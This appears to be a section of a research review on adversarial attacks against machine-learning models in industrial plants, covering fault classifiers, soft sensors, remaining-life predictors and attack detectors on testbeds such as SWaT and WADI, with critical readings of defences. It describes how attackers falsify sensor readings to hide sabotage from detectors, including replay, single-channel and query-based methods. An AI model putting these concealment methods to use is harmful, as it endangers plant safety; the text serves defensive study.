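Little work has followed the benchmark directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 studies of attacks and defences in industrial systems and finds that researchers test defences under simplified threat models and lack benchmarks made for industrial conditions. According to the review, a realistic attack on fault diagnosis has to keep readings within physically plausible ranges, and an attack on a controller can be judged only inside the feedback loop.

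### Defences and their cost on clean data

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested five known defences and one combination. Many work very well against one attack and fail against another. An attacker can choose the method, so a defence should be judged by its worst result, which the table gives for the TCN across the six attacks. For regularization and distillation, the "no attack" column shows accuracy under the weakest random noise.

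| Defence | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Training on PGD attacks of varied size | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Quantization to 32 levels | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| FGSM training with 256-level quantization | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

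**Adversarial training** adds attacked windows with their correct labels to the training data. The network then minimises

loss(f(x), y) + λ · loss(f(x′), y)

where x′ is the attacked window and λ sets its weight. With PGD attacks of many sizes up to 0.3, this was the only defence that held at every budget, but it lowered clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.77. Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a fault raises a single temperature by 0.4 standard deviations and changes nothing else. If an attacker can shift readings by 0.3, a normal temperature can appear as 0.3 and a faulty one as 0.1, so no threshold separates them. A network that must withstand such shifts has to give up on its faintest faults.

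Training on FGSM attacks of one fixed size, ε = 0.1, did not reduce the TCN's performance on clean data, but left it vulnerable to attacks at ε = 0.05 and 0.2. A network that tolerated every shift up to 0.1 would also tolerate 0.05, so the TCN had probably learned to recognise the pattern of the training attacks, in which every reading moves by exactly 0.1.

Whether PGD training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. At ε = 0.03, it raises accuracy by 29 percentage points on attacked windows and lowers it by 13 on all others, so it improves average accuracy only if more than 31% of windows are under attack. No plant expects attacks that often, but an attacker can choose the moment when an error does most harm. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share of attacked windows falls to about 0.4%.

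The autoencoder rebuilds each window before the diagnosis. It is trained to recover clean data from data with added noise, so it removes changes that do not resemble normal variation. It also removes some of the detail that distinguishes one fault from another, which explains the fall in clean accuracy to 0.77. Retraining the diagnosis network on rebuilt data helped only slightly, raising clean accuracy from 0.75 to 0.77. An attacker can also search for changes that the autoencoder does not remove, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues say that the autoencoder's own vulnerability still needs study.

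**Quantization** rounds each reading to one of a fixed number of levels. If readings range from −3 to 3 standard deviations, 32 levels lie about 0.19 apart. A shift of 0.03 then moves only about one reading in six to a different level, while a shift of 0.19 moves all of them. This fits the results, where protection is good at 0.03 and mostly gone at 0.09. Coarser levels absorb larger attacks but lose more information. Accuracy on clean data was 0.76 with 4 levels, 0.82 with 32 and 0.90 with 256. Quantization almost completely stopped DeepFool, with accuracy still at 0.81 at ε = 0.30. DeepFool changes readings just enough to change the diagnosis, and rounding undoes those changes. FGSM moves every reading by the full ε, and it reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.29.

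**Gradient regularization** penalises the network if its output changes when the input takes a tiny step (0.001 in the experiment) in the most damaging direction. This flattens the network's response near each training window but has no direct effect a hundred times further away, where an attack with ε = 0.1 ends up. At large budgets the protected network was less accurate than the unprotected one, with accuracy as low as 0.05 under C&W.

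**Distillation** trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, which a "temperature" *T* has softened:

probability of class i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the network's score for class *i*, and the experiment used T = 100. To reproduce a probability of 73% against 27% at this temperature, the second network needs scores that are 100 apart. When it then runs at the usual T = 1, a gap of 100 gives one class a probability of almost 100%, and the gradient almost vanishes. FGSM and PGD need that gradient to work out how to change the input, so accuracy at ε = 0.30 stayed at 0.87 and 0.81, respectively. However, the boundaries between diagnoses are as close as before. A surrogate model still has a usable gradient, and the surrogate attack cut accuracy to 0.26, lower than without any defence. An operator who tested distillation only with FGSM and PGD would therefore wrongly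 conclude that the model was safe.

**The combination** trains on FGSM attacks with ε = 0.1 and rounds readings to 256 levels. Clean accuracy stayed at 0.89, compared with 0.79 when readings were rounded to 32 levels. Rounding weakens the training attacks, so the network can learn from them without missing as many faint faults. By the same calculation as for PGD training, the combination is worth using at ε = 0.03 if just over 4% of windows are under attack, even when all errors count equally.

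Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe the defence as good protection except against large PGD attacks, but their results justify a harsher judgement. At ε = 0.06, PGD already reduced the TCN to 0.68 and the MLP to 0.54. At the same budget, the surrogate attack reduced the protected MLP to 0.55 and the unprotected one to 0.50. The surrogate was also an MLP, which probably helped the attack.

The protected MLP's accuracy under FGSM rises slightly, from 0.82 at ε = 0.03 to 0.84 at 0.30, which is another sign of trouble. An attacker with a larger budget can still make any smaller change, so the best possible attack never gets weaker as the budget grows. If measured accuracy rises, the attack method has missed stronger attacks. Readers of a vendor's robustness test can apply this check without access to the model.

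### An attacker with one instrument

An intruder may control a single transmitter and nothing else. Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, tested whether that is enough. Their attack may change only one of a sample's channels:

f(x + η) ≠ f(x), with ‖η‖₀ = 1 and ‖η‖₁ ≤ ε

The first condition, ‖η‖₀ = 1, requires exactly one entry of the change η to be nonzero, and the second limits the size of the change. The attack needs access to the model's outputs but not its internals. It alters one channel after another until the diagnosis changes.

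Zhuo and colleagues used 21 TEP faults plus normal operation, with about 500 samples of each. A deep neural network classified 75.8% of the test samples correctly, and they attacked only those. Changing one reading by 10% of its value altered the diagnosis in 36.5% of cases, and a 20% change did so in 62.6%. Overall accuracy would fall from 75.8% to about 48% and 28%, respectively. In one example, a 10% change to a single channel made the network diagnose fault 6 as fault 17 with almost 100% confidence. Two older classifiers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method, were somewhat less vulnerable but also less accurate without an attack.

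An engineer needs to convert the percentages to physical units before using them. The researchers scaled each channel from 0 to 1, and "10%" means a tenth of the scaled value. On a temperature channel that ranges from 100 to 140 °C, a reading of 120 °C becomes 0.5, so the attacker may shift it by 2 °C. A reading of 104 °C becomes 0.1, so the attacker may shift it by only 0.4 °C.

A more serious limitation is that the tests let the attacker search for a vulnerable channel. An attack counted as successful if altering at least one of the 52 channels could change the diagnosis. A real intruder with access to one instrument is limited to whichever one the break-in reached, so the differences between channels matter more than the averages. Small changes to channels 17 and 48 were enough to change the diagnosis, whereas channels 3 and 26 were highly resistant. Zhuo and colleagues traced this to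 the network's gradient, which in one example was about ten times as large along channel 48 as along a resistant channel. An operator can run the same analysis on a new model to learn which transmitters need the most protection.

Fault 7 was the hardest to disguise. Faults 15, 16 and 21 were easy to disguise, and the network also classified them poorly without an attack, so low confidence on clean data is a warning sign. If the size of the change is unlimited, an average of 31 channels could each be altered alone to make the network diagnose fault 4 as fault 11. This wrong diagnosis would still send the crew to the right equipment, because in the simulation's standard numbering both faults disturb the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, one as a sudden step and the other as random variation.

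For a given total distance between true and altered readings, the single-channel attack on TEP was about as successful as PGD, which changes every channel. This comparison favours the single-channel attack because the distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. A shift of 0.10 on one channel therefore counts the same as a shift of 0.014 on each of 52 channels, which is much less noticeable.

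Engineers often inspect process data on a plot that condenses all channels into two or three dimensions. Zhuo and colleagues started their attack with the channels that affect such a plot least. In one type of plot, this reduced the average displacement of the altered points from 0.110 to 0.007. A point that looks ordinary on the plot is therefore no evidence that the readings are genuine.

As a defence, the researchers trained the network on attacks that alter only the half of the channels with the steepest gradients. Its accuracy on clean data was 0.63 percentage points higher than the undefended network's and 2.27 points higher than with FGSM training on all channels. However, FGSM training protected the network better against large changes.

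Each sample in this study is a single moment, so the attacker changes one number. To attack a model that reads 32 time steps, the attacker would have to supply 32 false values for the same instrument that form a believable sequence. *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors* supports the broader conclusion with data from outside the process industries. Attackers who controlled some of the sensors usually succeeded without seeing the current values of the others, provided they knew well enough how those sensors normally behave.

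### Soft sensors

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, studied a soft sensor that helps control the growth of silicon crystals. It uses eight measurements, such as heater power and crystal diameter, to estimate the ratio of the crystal's pulling speed to the temperature gradient where the crystal forms. This ratio determines how many defects the crystal will have.

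The researchers trained a smaller surrogate model on the same process and attacked the surrogate. Their method takes 20 steps of 0.0025, so it can shift each input by at most 5% of its range. It pulls the estimate towards the value given by a physics-based model of the process, rather than pushing it as far as possible, because operators use that model as a cross-check. The soft sensor's average error rose from 0.0012 to 0.0031, but the false estimates differed from the physics-based model by only 0.0002 on average, so the cross-check would not have detected the attack.

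These figures also show that the accuracy of the physics-based model limits the attack. If the false estimates nearly match that model and are still wrong by 0.0031, the model itself must be wrong by about 0.003. A more accurate model would limit the attacker to smaller errors. An older method from *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* ignores plausibility and raised the error to 0.0114, but Guo and colleagues consider shifts of this size too conspicuous to be practical. The older method's tests on ammonia synthesis suggested that a false estimate could, for instance, lead engineers or actuators to cut the feed or lower the reaction temperature needlessly. These consequences remain untested because neither study let the estimate control a process.

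Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error under attack from 0.0031 to 0.0017 but raised the error on unaltered data from 0.0012 to 0.0034, slightly above the undefended sensor's error under attack. Guo and colleagues then trained the network so that a second network could not tell from its internal features whether an input had been altered. This brought the error to 0.0010 on unaltered data and 0.0011 under the attack used in training. Under a different attack, it reduced the error only from 0.0032 to 0.0031. The test set had 200 attacked samples from one process.

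In June 2026, Guo, Li and colleagues from the same group published a follow-up online, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*. It combines a detector, which rejects inputs with larger changes, with a specially trained soft sensor, which has to cope with the small changes that get through. On a soft sensor for the thermal deformation of a rotor, the detector classified inputs with more than 98% accuracy. The small changes raised the error of even the undefended sensor by only about 8 to 36%, depending on the attack. This is encouraging because the attacks that are hardest to detect also do the least damage. However, all four attack methods are older than the detector, so none was designed to evade it.

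### Remaining-life predictors

Predictive-maintenance models estimate how long a machine can run before it fails. An estimate that is too low leads to needless maintenance, and one that is too high can delay a repair until the machine breaks down. Most attack studies use simulated aircraft engines, because public data on them are plentiful. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) attacked three types of neural network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and an iterated version, which did more damage. The false estimates from a convolutional network followed the usual downward trend but at the wrong level, so an engineer looking at the curve would see an engine ageing normally with plenty of life left.

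*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) provides the most informative test of defences because it lets the attacker adapt to each one. Its data cover 100 simulated engines and 10,196 windows of 30 operating cycles each. The basic attack adds one precomputed change to every window, so it needs no calculation while it runs. It moved the estimated life by 65 cycles on average, on a scale that ends at 125. However, overlapping windows would give one reading several false values unless the precomputed change is the same at every time step.

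The table shows how often healthy engines, with more than 60 cycles left, received an order for immediate maintenance.

| Defence | Precomputed attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Outlier detector | 0% | 50.4% |
| Check against the engine's own history | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector measures how far a window lies from typical training data. It stopped every precomputed attack, but its score has no physical meaning, so nothing limits how far an attacker can move the estimate while keeping the score low. The median undetected shift was 54 cycles. The history check assumes that, without a repair, an engine's remaining life cannot increase and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of operation. It sends any estimate that breaks this rule by more than a set tolerance to a human. On clean data, it flagged 2.7%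 of windows.

The more dangerous attack makes a failing engine look healthy. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that a missed failure costs $50,000 and an unnecessary service $200. A one-time attack hid 15.1% of critical windows under a simple range check, which tests only whether the estimate is physically possible, and none under the history check.

A patient attacker can still defeat this check. It compares each new estimate with those it has already accepted, so a false value within the tolerance becomes part of the reference for the next one. An idealised attacker who began when the engine started to wear and shifted the estimate slightly each time caused false maintenance orders in 63.8% of healthy windows. A stricter tolerance slowed this drift but did not stop it. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that only a reference the attacker cannot influence can stop it. For a plant, this could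 be a periodic inspection or an instrument on a separate network.

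## Benchmark and testbed tests of attack detectors

An attack detector has to recognise sabotage even when the saboteur alters the readings to hide it. Researchers have tested detectors against such concealment since at least 2017. They tested a few detectors at first and fourteen in 2026.

### A detector that predicts the next reading

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, tried to hide SWaT's staged attacks from a recurrent neural network. The network predicts the next reading on each channel from up to 100 earlier ones. The detector takes the residual *r*, this time with its sign, and keeps only the part that exceeds normal variation:

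R⁺ = max(0, r − μ − σ)

R⁻ = min(0, r − μ + σ)

Here μ and σ are the residual's mean and standard deviation in normal operation. The detector adds up each quantity over the last ten readings and raises an alarm if a sum crosses the channel's threshold. Suppose a tank level has μ = 0 and σ = 1 mm, the threshold is 15 mm and a reading arrives every second. A steady residual of 3 mm adds 2 mm per second and sets off the alarm after eight seconds, while one of 0.9 mm adds nothing, so it never sets off the alarm.

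The network monitored 12 flow and level channels, or 26 when pumps and valves were included. Zizzo and colleagues left out the chemical sensors because many of their normal readings drifted far outside the range in the training data.

The attacker knows the detector's internals and has two methods. One is to send the detector its own prediction as the next reading, so that the residual on that channel is zero. The other is to adjust a series of false readings until the residual sums on all channels, including the unaltered ones, stay below their thresholds. The second method is harder than attacking an image classifier, where the attacker aims for a fixed wrong label. The detector compares each false reading with an earlier prediction and also uses it to make later ones. Moving the readings closer to the old predictions therefore produces new predictions, which may be further from the readings.

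With the 12 continuous channels, the detector caught 24 of 34 staged attacks. The attacker then hid 23 of those 24 for their entire duration by altering 2.87 channels on average. With all 26 channels, the detector caught 29 attacks, and the attacker hid 27 of them by altering 3.74 channels on average.

Of the 23 attacks, ten needed only one false channel, seven needed two, and the other six needed between five and ten. Those six had set off alarms on many channels at once. In one of the attacks that needed only one false channel, the plant drained a tank too far and four channels raised alarms. Falsifying the level reading sent to the detector stopped all four alarms, because the detector also uses that level to predict the flows.

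This is a worst-case test because the attacker knows how the plant will behave throughout the attack, apart from random sensor noise, and starts altering data up to 400 seconds before the attack begins. The unknown noise caused all three failures. However, ten of the 23 successes used only the prediction method, which needs a copy of the detector but no forecast of the plant's behavior.

The attacker could also send the detector different values from those the PLCs received. Zizzo and colleagues contrast this with *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, where a single false stream had to mislead the PLC and look normal to the detector. That study found no effective attack, even for an attacker who knew the detector and every future state of the plant. Where the detector gets its data therefore matters as much as its design. If it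 reads the same signal as the PLC, the attacker has to satisfy both at once, but if it takes its data from the SCADA system, the attacker can falsify the link between the PLCs and SCADA separately.

### A few channels out of many

Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder that raises an alarm when its average squared rebuilding error across all *n* channels is too large:

(1/n) Σ dᵢ² > θ

Here dᵢ is the reconstruction error on channel *i*. The threshold θ is the 99.5th percentile of the error on the training data, and the detector averages the error over recent readings to reduce false alarms. It flagged about 1% of normal readings, and its recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

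Averaging makes the detector vulnerable to an attacker who can alter only a few channels. Suppose a disturbance produces a squared error of 1 on 4 of 82 channels and 0.01 on the rest. The average is 0.058, which exceeds an alarm threshold of 0.03. If the attacker reduces the error on those four channels to 0.01, the average falls to 0.01 and the alarm stops.

The white-box attack repeatedly picks the channel with the largest error, tries other values from that channel's normal range and keeps the one that lowers the average error most. The black-box attack never queries the detector. It uses the attacker's own autoencoder, trained on intercepted normal data, to turn disturbed readings into normal-looking ones. The table shows the detector's recall after each attack and after a replay.

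| Dataset and channels altered | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL, one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The result for four WADI channels assumes that the attacker happens to control the most useful ones, because Erba and colleagues selected those channels for each staged attack. But the white-box attack did just as well with the channels of a single PLC. The black-box attack was somewhat weaker when the attacker could read and alter only one PLC's channels, reducing recall to 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI. On BATADAL, an attacker who controlled all channels and prepared the attack with only a random 5% of one year's normal data still reduced recall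 to 0.22 on average.

The white-box attack stops as soon as the error drops below θ. In an example from WADI, the black-box attack pushed the error much lower, close to zero for most of the disturbance. Lowering θ would therefore expose the white-box attack first, although the black-box attack requires less knowledge.

### Why partial replay raises alarms

Replaying all 43 BATADAL channels reduced the detector's recall to zero, but replaying 25 channels raised it to 0.94, higher than without any concealment. A partial replay can expose the attack because the old data may conflict with the live data. The replayed channels agree with one another because they come from the same earlier day, and the live channels also agree with one another, but a pump that is running now may not match a tank level from three days ago.

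If the attacker replays *k* of *n* channels, k(n − k) pairs contain one replayed and one live channel. With 43 channels, there are 82 such pairs when the attacker replays 2 channels, 450 when the attacker replays 25, 120 for 40, and none for all 43. Many of these pairs have no physical connection, but the count helps explain why recall was highest when the attacker replayed about half of the channels.

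Operators cannot count on a detector to catch a replay attack that covers only some of the channels. The rule from Erba and colleagues that replay needs at least 95% of the channels fits BATADAL better than WADI. In WADI, replaying 70 of the 82 channels (85%) still reduced recall to 0.55, and replaying four well-chosen channels reduced it to 0.44. In BATADAL, replaying one PLC's channels reduced recall to 0.36, perhaps because they belong to one part of the network and have few links to the rest.

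The predictive detector on SWaT was harder to fool with replayed data. Zizzo and colleagues had to replay an average of 10.26 of 26 channels, and the detector still caught six attacks. When the attacker could replay only continuous channels, replay hid only two attacks, because the old flows and levels did not match the live states of pumps and valves.

### A live test on the WADI testbed

Erba and colleagues also ran their detector on the WADI testbed itself, where it received data from 62 channels every ten seconds. They first collected 15 hours of normal data. In a seven-hour check without attacks, the detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. They then manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways, for between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector detected four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, but none when either concealment method was used.

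The black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds per time step, far less than the sampling interval, so computing speed is no obstacle for it. The white-box attack took 0.60 seconds on average on the WADI dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds. WADI has one reading per second, so the white-box attack probably took longer than the sampling interval on some steps.

The live test is weaker evidence about whether an attacker could get the access needed, because the attacker controlled all 62 channels and the researchers simulated the change to the readings. Five short disturbances are also too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

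### Training on adversarial samples

Adversarial training requires a class of anomalous examples, which a detector trained only on normal data lacks. Erba and colleagues therefore argue that this defence does not apply to their autoencoder. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, instead trained classifiers on both normal and attack readings.

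Researchers altered SWaT's attack recording with the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the inputs that most influence a model's output. They trained three tree-based classifiers on the resulting 112,480 samples plus 410,400 readings from normal operation, then tested them on the original attack recording. The best, a gradient boosting classifier, reached 95% accuracy.

The test recording contains 396,019 normal readings and 53,900 attack readings, so the random forest reached 88% accuracy without raising any alarms. Gradient boosting caught 34,060 attack readings with no false alarms, a recall of 0.63. The published recall of 1.0 is misleading because Mustafa and colleagues count normal readings as the positive class.

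Mustafa and colleagues call the test attacks unseen because the classifiers never received the original attack readings. However, the training samples were altered versions of data from the same recording. There were a quarter as many training samples as rows in the recording, which suggests that the researchers altered one quarter of it. If they selected that quarter at random, nearly every attack in the test also contributed to the training data. A new kind of sabotage could be much harder to recognise.

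The test also used the staged attacks as recorded, without disguising them, so it measured whether adversarial samples help a classifier recognise ordinary sabotage. It did not measure resistance to evasion.

### Fourteen detectors under the same attack

In June 2026, Ghosh and colleagues published results for 14 detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. Their attacker sees only whether the detector raises an alarm. Their query-based attack, CorrShift, works on one batch of readings at a time, such as one minute of SWaT data. It tries one set of shifts per sensor channel and keeps the set that causes the most wrong answers. The surrogate attacks train up to three neural networks to imitate the detector, choose the one that imitates it best and apply FGSM or PGD to it.

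The table gives recall and the share of normal readings that set off an alarm, first without an attack and then under CorrShift. The false-alarm figures are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. Detectors 13 and 14 are adversarially trained versions of detectors 3 and 7.

| Detector | Dataset | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Random forest | SWaT | 0.98 / 0 | 1% / 100% |
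| 2 Support vector machine | SWaT | 0.85 / 1.00 | 3% / 100% |
| 3 Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.85 / 0 | 16% / 43% |
| 4 One-class support vector machine | SWaT | 0.69 / 0 | 0.3% / 86% |
| 5 Decision tree | SWaT | 0.93 / 0 | 17% / 100% |
| 6 Neural network with smoothing filter | SWaT | 0.85 / 0.98 | 0.5% / 37% |
| 7 Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.51 / 0 | 30% / 100% |
| 8 Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.55 / 0.37 | 19% / 100% |
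| 9 Kernel regression | BATADAL | 0.63 / 0 | 29% / 100% |
| 10 Recurrent autoencoder | SWaT | 0.80 / 0 | 18% / 100% |
| 11 Deep neural network | SWaT | 0.70 / 0 | 6% / 99% |
| 12 Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.99 / 0 | 0.2% / 100% |
| 13 Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.85 / 0 | 16% / 100% |
| 14 Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.59 / 0.37 | 32% / 75% |

Ten of the 14 detectors missed almost every attack reading. The convolutional network was the best detector on clean data but failed completely. This supports the warning in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that good results on clean data are not evidence of robustness.

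Detector 2 is one of two detectors that Ghosh and colleagues credit with some robustness, because its recall stayed high. But its accuracy under attack was 0.1214, almost exactly the share of attack readings in SWaT, and a detector gets this score by flagging every reading. It would have raised false alarms on all 395,336 normal readings, more than four and a half days of data at one reading per second. Operators would switch it off, and an attacker trying to cause alert fatigue would have succeeded.

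Detector 6 seems more resistant to CorrShift, which hid almost nothing from it. It smooths each channel over 101 readings, which dilutes a shift that lasts only one minute. A longer shift might get through the filter more easily. But the detector also flagged 37% of normal readings, equivalent to almost nine hours of false alarms a day.

Some of the other failures are weak evidence about adversarial attacks because the detectors performed poorly even without one. All four BATADAL detectors flagged at least 19% of normal readings without an attack. Their clean accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.78, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 0.90. The unequal false-alarm rates also make the detectors hard to compare. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate and finds that detection rates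 on a simulator do not carry over to a real plant.

Five detectors scored an accuracy of zero, meaning they misclassified essentially every reading. This is surprising because a one-minute batch at the start of a staged attack contains both normal and attack readings, and one constant shift would have to make the detectors misclassify both kinds. The test may have processed the two kinds separately, which would require labels for every reading. The broad finding that these detectors are fragile is credible, but the exact zeros need independent replication.

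The surrogate attacks were generally weaker. Against the random forest, FGSM on a surrogate left recall at 0.71 but caused false alarms on about 59% of normal readings. This imbalance arose partly because the settings allowed shifts 100 times as large on normal readings as on attack readings. When Ghosh and colleagues allowed the larger shifts on attack readings too, recall rose to 0.76. The higher limit still permitted the smaller shifts, so the surrogate attacks must have missed stronger options.

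### Would simple checks have caught the shifts?

CorrShift could shift each sensor channel by 1% of its range, which is 4 cm for a tank level with a 4 m range. However, the published pseudocode applies the shift twice to the channel it is testing. CorrShift keeps every reading within its valid range, so a range check would not detect the shift.

A balance check would also often miss it. If a flow meter has a range of 0 to 0.05 m³/s, the permitted shift is 0.0005 m³/s. Opposite shifts on two such meters create an imbalance of 0.001 m³/s, which a realistic check might have to tolerate.

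The attack is easier to detect at the border between batches, because the shift is constant within a batch but can change direction in the next one. The level reading could then jump by 8 cm in a second, while the water in the example tank rises by only 0.2 cm. A limit on the rate of change would catch this jump. An attacker might avoid detection by changing the shift gradually, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test such an attack or any balance check.

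More importantly, shifts this small do not conceal the sabotage. If a staged attack raises a tank 50 cm above its normal level, a 4 cm shift still leaves the reading at least 46 cm too high. An operator or fixed alarm limit that would have caught the original disturbance will almost certainly still catch it. The attacks by Erba and colleagues are more dangerous in this respect because they can replace the disturbed readings with entirely different values. CorrShift mainly shows that learned detectors can miss a disturbance that is still plain to see in the data, which is a good reason to keep conventional alarms alongside them.

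### What adversarial training achieved

The results for the two adversarially trained detectors in the benchmark are not encouraging. Naive Bayes had a recall of zero under attack with or without the training, and its false alarm rate rose from 43% to 100%. On clean data, its accuracy, precision and recall matched the untrained version's to four decimal places, so the training may have changed very little. The decision tree's recall under attack rose from zero to 0.37, but it still flagged three quarters of normal readings.

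The 95% accuracy on SWaT was measured without evasion, so these failures do not contradict it. They also do not prove that adversarial training is useless, because Naive Bayes describes each channel by little more than an average and a spread, which limits what it can learn from altered samples. *Baiting AI* (2026) reports that adversarial training improved the precision, recall and F1 score (a combination of the two) of neural network detectors by 5 to 8% or more.

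A convincing test would involve training a capable detector, letting the attacker prepare new changes against the trained version, and measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Pozdnyakov and colleagues came closer to this in fault diagnosis and found that training on attacks of one size left the model vulnerable to attacks of other sizes. Until someone runs such a test on attack detectors, operators should not treat adversarial training as proof of protection.

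### Transfer between detectors

An attacker who cannot obtain the plant's detector may prepare false readings against a different one. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same data and design as their first, then gave it the false readings they had prepared for the first. With continuous channels, 18 of the 23 attacks that had escaped the first detector also escaped the second. When pumps and valves were included, 15 of 27 escaped both.

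Attacks that started from the detector's own predictions transferred best. Of the 23 attacks, 19 had used these predictions in some form, but only two of the five failures with continuous channels had. The pure optimisation method is designed to stay below 90% of each threshold, so its result can easily exceed a threshold on a slightly different detector. Retraining a detector may therefore expose some prepared attacks, but it is a weak defence if the attacker leaves a wider margin.

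The black-box attack by Erba and colleagues depends less on the particular detector because it imitates the plant's normal behaviour. When the attacker controlled all BATADAL channels, the attack cut the recall of a recurrent detector from 0.63 to 0.12 and that of a convolutional detector from 0.67 to 0.18. With control of ten channels, it cut recall to 0.29 and 0.38, respectively. The three detector designs they tested had learned the behaviour of the same plant, and readings that one classified as normal were usually classified as normal by the others.

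Ghosh and colleagues tested four pairs of detectors. The table gives the share of altered readings that succeeded against the second detector.

| Prepared against | Used on | CorrShift | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Deep neural network | 1 Random forest | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 7 Decision tree | 8 Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 8 Nearest neighbours | 7 Decision tree | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 5 Decision tree | 12 Convolutional network | 0.12 | 0.12 |

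In the three pairs with high rates, both detectors use windows of four readings. In the last pair, the decision tree uses four-reading windows, but the convolutional network processes each reading separately. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly between detectors that treat time differently, and recommend using a mix of such detectors as a defence.

The low figure may mean the opposite. Both attacks have a success rate of 0.1214. Detector 2 had the same accuracy when it flagged everything, so this number is also the share of attack readings. If success means a wrong answer, the convolutional network would produce this rate by calling every reading normal. It would then have raised no false alarms but missed all the sabotage, which is the ideal outcome for a concealment attack. Only separate figures for attack and normal readings could settle this, and an operator should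 ask for them before relying on a mix of detectors.

### Access to the detector's answers

CorrShift requires the detector's response to each attempt. Ghosh and colleagues assume that an attacker can get this by querying the detector or watching for alerts. Erba and colleagues reject the assumption for industrial plants because a query could set off the alarm. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, add that operators increasingly log queries, limit their rate and look for suspicious patterns. In their comparison, a query-based attack needed 10 queries for one type of malicious traffic but about 329,000 for another.

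CorrShift's design supports the sceptics. SWaT has 25 sensor channels, not counting pumps and valves, so the attack needs about 25 queries for each one-minute batch, or roughly 187,000 for the whole recording. Each query submits a different version of the same minute, but a live detector receives each minute only once, so an attacker can't try 25 versions and send the best one. The attack also needs the complete batch to calculate the shifts, and by then the live readings have already gone to the detector.

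Querying is more plausible if the attacker has stolen a copy of the detector and can test it elsewhere without raising an alarm. The attacker may then also be able to read the model's internals, so the test is no longer truly black-box. Querying the live detector is also less risky if it already produces many false alarms. A few more alarms will hardly stand out if it flags 30% of normal readings, but they would be conspicuous if it flagged only 0.2%.

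An attacker who cannot query the detector is still a threat. The black-box attack by Erba and colleagues made no queries, yet it reduced recall to 0.14 on BATADAL and 0.31 on WADI when the attacker controlled every channel. An operator whose detector and alerts are well protected can reasonably give the CorrShift results less weight, but should still test the detector against an attacker who has only recordings of normal operation.

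### Misleading a detector through timing

Attackers can also mislead a detector without changing the readings. Some detectors monitor network traffic and calculate statistics, such as the number of messages, over fixed periods. In October 2026, Ennaji and colleagues showed that changes in message timing can distort these statistics even when the content stays the same. Their attack needs no queries and no model of normal traffic.

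The effect of changing message timing depended strongly on the type of traffic. With the largest permitted changes, a neural network missed 96% of the periods it had previously flagged in one category, but less than 2% in several others. Part of the attack's success in sparse traffic came from periods that no longer contained any messages, which left the detector nothing to judge. The experiments used general industrial network data, so they do not show how a detector of abnormal tank levels or pressures would respond.

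A check for clock drift, which compares when messages arrive with when they are expected, offered some protection. In the category where Ennaji and colleagues tested the check most fully, 92% of the altered traffic passed it when the timing changes were smallest, but only 34% passed when they were largest.

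## Tests in which the training data are corrupted

In an evasion attack, every new reading has to get past the detector. If false readings enter the training data, the detector itself changes, and it may then miss a later attack even if the readings are not disguised.

### How false readings become part of "normal"

Most attack detectors learn from long records that nobody has labelled reading by reading. Engineers assume that the plant ran normally during that time, but such an assumption can be wrong even for well-known public data. In *CLEANet*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) found both obvious jumps and subtler anomalies in the supposedly clean training data from a set of eBay servers.

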